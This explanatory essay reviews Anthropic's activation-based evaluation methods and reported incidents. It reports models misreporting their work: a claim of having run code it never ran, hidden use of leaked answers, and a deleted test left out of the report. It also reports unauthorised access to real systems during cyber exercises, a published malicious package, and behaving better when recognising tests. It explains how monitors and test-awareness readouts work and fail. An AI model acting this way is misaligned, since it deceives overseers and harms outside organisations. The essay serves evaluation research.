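A developer has its own model's weights, so it can look in the activations for signs that the model has recognised a test. Developers publish some of this work in system cards, the long reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has about 30 pages on activations, and the cards for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 report similar work. Anthropic's practice does not show how much comparable work OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, does or publishes.

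### Combining output tests, reasoning and activations

Anthropic's main behavioural test is an automated audit in which one model sets up scenarios to draw out unwanted behaviour from the model under test, and a grader scores the transcripts. The scores show only what the model did, but its chain of thought sometimes shows why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a fall in honesty on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. In its chain of thought, the model recognised that some claims it made were false, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its answers alone could not have shown this. It made the claims anyway because the system prompt called for them and the model judged them "low-harm".

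Evaluators can detect other problems from the log alone, without examining the model's internal state. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in an earlier version of the program. In 70.1% of cases, the model used a leaked answer without telling the user. An output benchmark that only ran the code would count those tasks as solved.

Anthropic examines a model's activations when it can't explain the model's behaviour from the text or the log. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, each of which tends to be active for one kind of content, and researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. An activation verbalizer, a kind of tool that later reports call a natural language autoencoder, is a language model trained to describe the activations at a single point in the text in ordinary words.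 Verbalizers can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears at several points. Researchers test whether the activations affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it.

Anthropic also used features to search for problems while it trained Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts in which the activity of features for concepts such as deception was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. This kind of search is good at finding examples of a behaviour but can't show how common it is.

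### Three cases

In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had no tool for running code and had not run anything. At the words "wins decisively", the verbalizer described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

Anyone who knew which tools the model had could have worked out without the readout that the claim was false. The readout suggests that the model had information that the result was invented, rather than having lost track of what it had done, but Anthropic did not test whether this information affected what the model wrote. The case came from transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic lists ten patterns found in these transcripts, including one in which the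 model seemed to decide on a harmful action before reasoning about it, but does not give the number of cases for each.

In another case, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively and to take its time. The model made one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and ended the task. The verbalizer's descriptions of the final message mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although a counter showed that the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because of a mistaken sense that it was running out. The verbalizer might instead have produced a common explanation for a search that had plainly ended early. Rerunning the task without the counter, or with a much larger number on it, would be an easy way to help decide between these explanations.

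The remaining case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. The task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and left out the deletion. Both the deletion and the omission are visible in the log. The verbalizer's output added repeated mentions of a grader, at about 10% of the points in the text, although the model had never written about grading.

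The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader in the same transcript. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the signal was frequent, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, but the prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so the verbalizer's output could have reflected what the model had read. Anthropic says it did not test whether the awareness affected the model's actions.

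### Testing whether a readout matters

Anthropic ran a causal test of grader awareness on a version of Mythos 5. It first applied the verbalizer at 50 random points in each of a set of coding transcripts from training. Signs of grader awareness were more common in tasks where a model could easily earn reward by pleasing the grader, and simple probes produced similar results. Anthropic then computed the difference between the activations for "The Assistant is writing code" and those for similar sentences that mentioned grading, and used this difference to steer the model away from grading.

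The model less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. The reward for its behaviour on these tasks also fell. Anthropic saw little change in the substance of the solutions but did not measure this. The representation of a grader therefore seems to have affected how the model presented its work more than the work itself.

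A feature's name may not capture its full meaning. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for credentials that the user had not given it, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening it also made the search less likely, but in this case the model carried out the task by ordinary means. Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. An active feature of this kind is a reason to read the transcript, but it is not enough to predict whether the model will take the risky action or refuse.

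### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may take more care than it would in real use. In one simulation, Mythos 5 encountered a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. In its chain of thought, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

Models' ability to recognise tests has already changed what developers publish. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios, such as one meant to elicit blackmail, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

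Counting a model's written remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation from the automated audits, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. A grading model judged whether the verbalizer's description showed awareness of a test.

| Setting | Turns with signs of recognition |
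|---|---|
| Automated audits | 7.6%, mostly not put into words |
| Internal coding sessions (about 2,700 turns) | 0.3%, never put into words |

Another 9.4% of the audit turns were ambiguous. The share also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. A conversation has many turns, and nearly 29% of the conversations in the audits contained at least some recognition that the model did not write down.

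The coding sessions are a rough check on false alarms, because a model doing real work is not being tested. There were seven alarms in 2,700 turns, which is a low rate. But the coding sessions were ordinary work, while the audits included a request to buy uranium and a customer who seemed suicidal. The verbalizer may describe any dramatic conversation as a safety test, whether or not the model has recognised one. Anthropic accepts that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real situations with high stakes. Real conversations on equally serious subjects would make a better comparison. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

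Anthropic also altered the recognition of being tested in an early version of the model. It built three directions from pairs of prompts, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, and weakened each direction during the audits. As a control, it steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Weakening the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with harmful requests increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the directions weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

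These results suggest that recognising tests improved the model's scores somewhat. The train sentences show that steering in general does not cause the effect. They can't rule out that the three directions also represent caution more broadly, since prompts about tests and monitoring probably differ from their counterparts in more than one way. A stricter control would use a direction for a safety-related idea unrelated to testing.

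### Treating the real internet as a simulation

A model can also misbehave because it mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

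Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew part of that explanation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the result as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the result as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address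 whether it was real for 27%.

Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, but part of it comes from a difference in context. The instructions had told the original model that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to doubt that a website was real. The copies saw each result without that context. Giving the copies the same instructions, but not the model's earlier reasoning, would separate the effect of the false information from the effect of the model's commitment to its plan.

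Editing the transcript and running the model again from that point gives better evidence about what drove its actions.

| Change to the Mythos 5 transcript | Effect |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside its limits about 45% of the time |
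| Added an explicit statement that the system was on the live internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Added a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before the action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

The first two results fit a model that goes ahead unless it is nearly certain that the target is real. That would be reckless even if the model sincerely believed the target was probably simulated. The reminders suggest that it also tended to continue what it was already doing.

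The model's answers to questions were no more dependable than its reasoning. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of cases. This rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

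The activations add little evidence, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in its reasoning at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the verbalizer's description of its activations indicated that something was real. One description refers to "a real Stripe Checkout page", which might mean only that a working payment page had loaded. Anthropic does not report how often the verbalizer produces such descriptions when the surroundings really are simulated, so it is hard to know whether 19% is high.

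The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's website but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero. An unreleased research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Even a close reading of a single transcript therefore can't show whether good behaviour was typical.

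Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right this time, the test can't establish whether they would make the same mistake on the real internet. Recognizing the test may have made them behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better in a test they recognize than they would in use. The score could therefore be misleading in either direction.

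### What outsiders can check

Unlike most academic studies of activations, these assessments cover leading models in long, realistic tasks. But they are much harder for others to check, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments, as they can with open models, and have to rely on the transcripts, tools and examples that Anthropic chooses.

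Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with its actions. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention access to weights or activations. Some outside groups also run the models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for those tests.

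Other reviewers have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but does not evaluate the models.

Developers could make their activation results easier to judge, without releasing weights, by publishing error rates from cases where the truth is known. For the browser game, they would apply the verbalizer to sessions in which the model had actually run the code, and count how often it wrongly described the result as invented.
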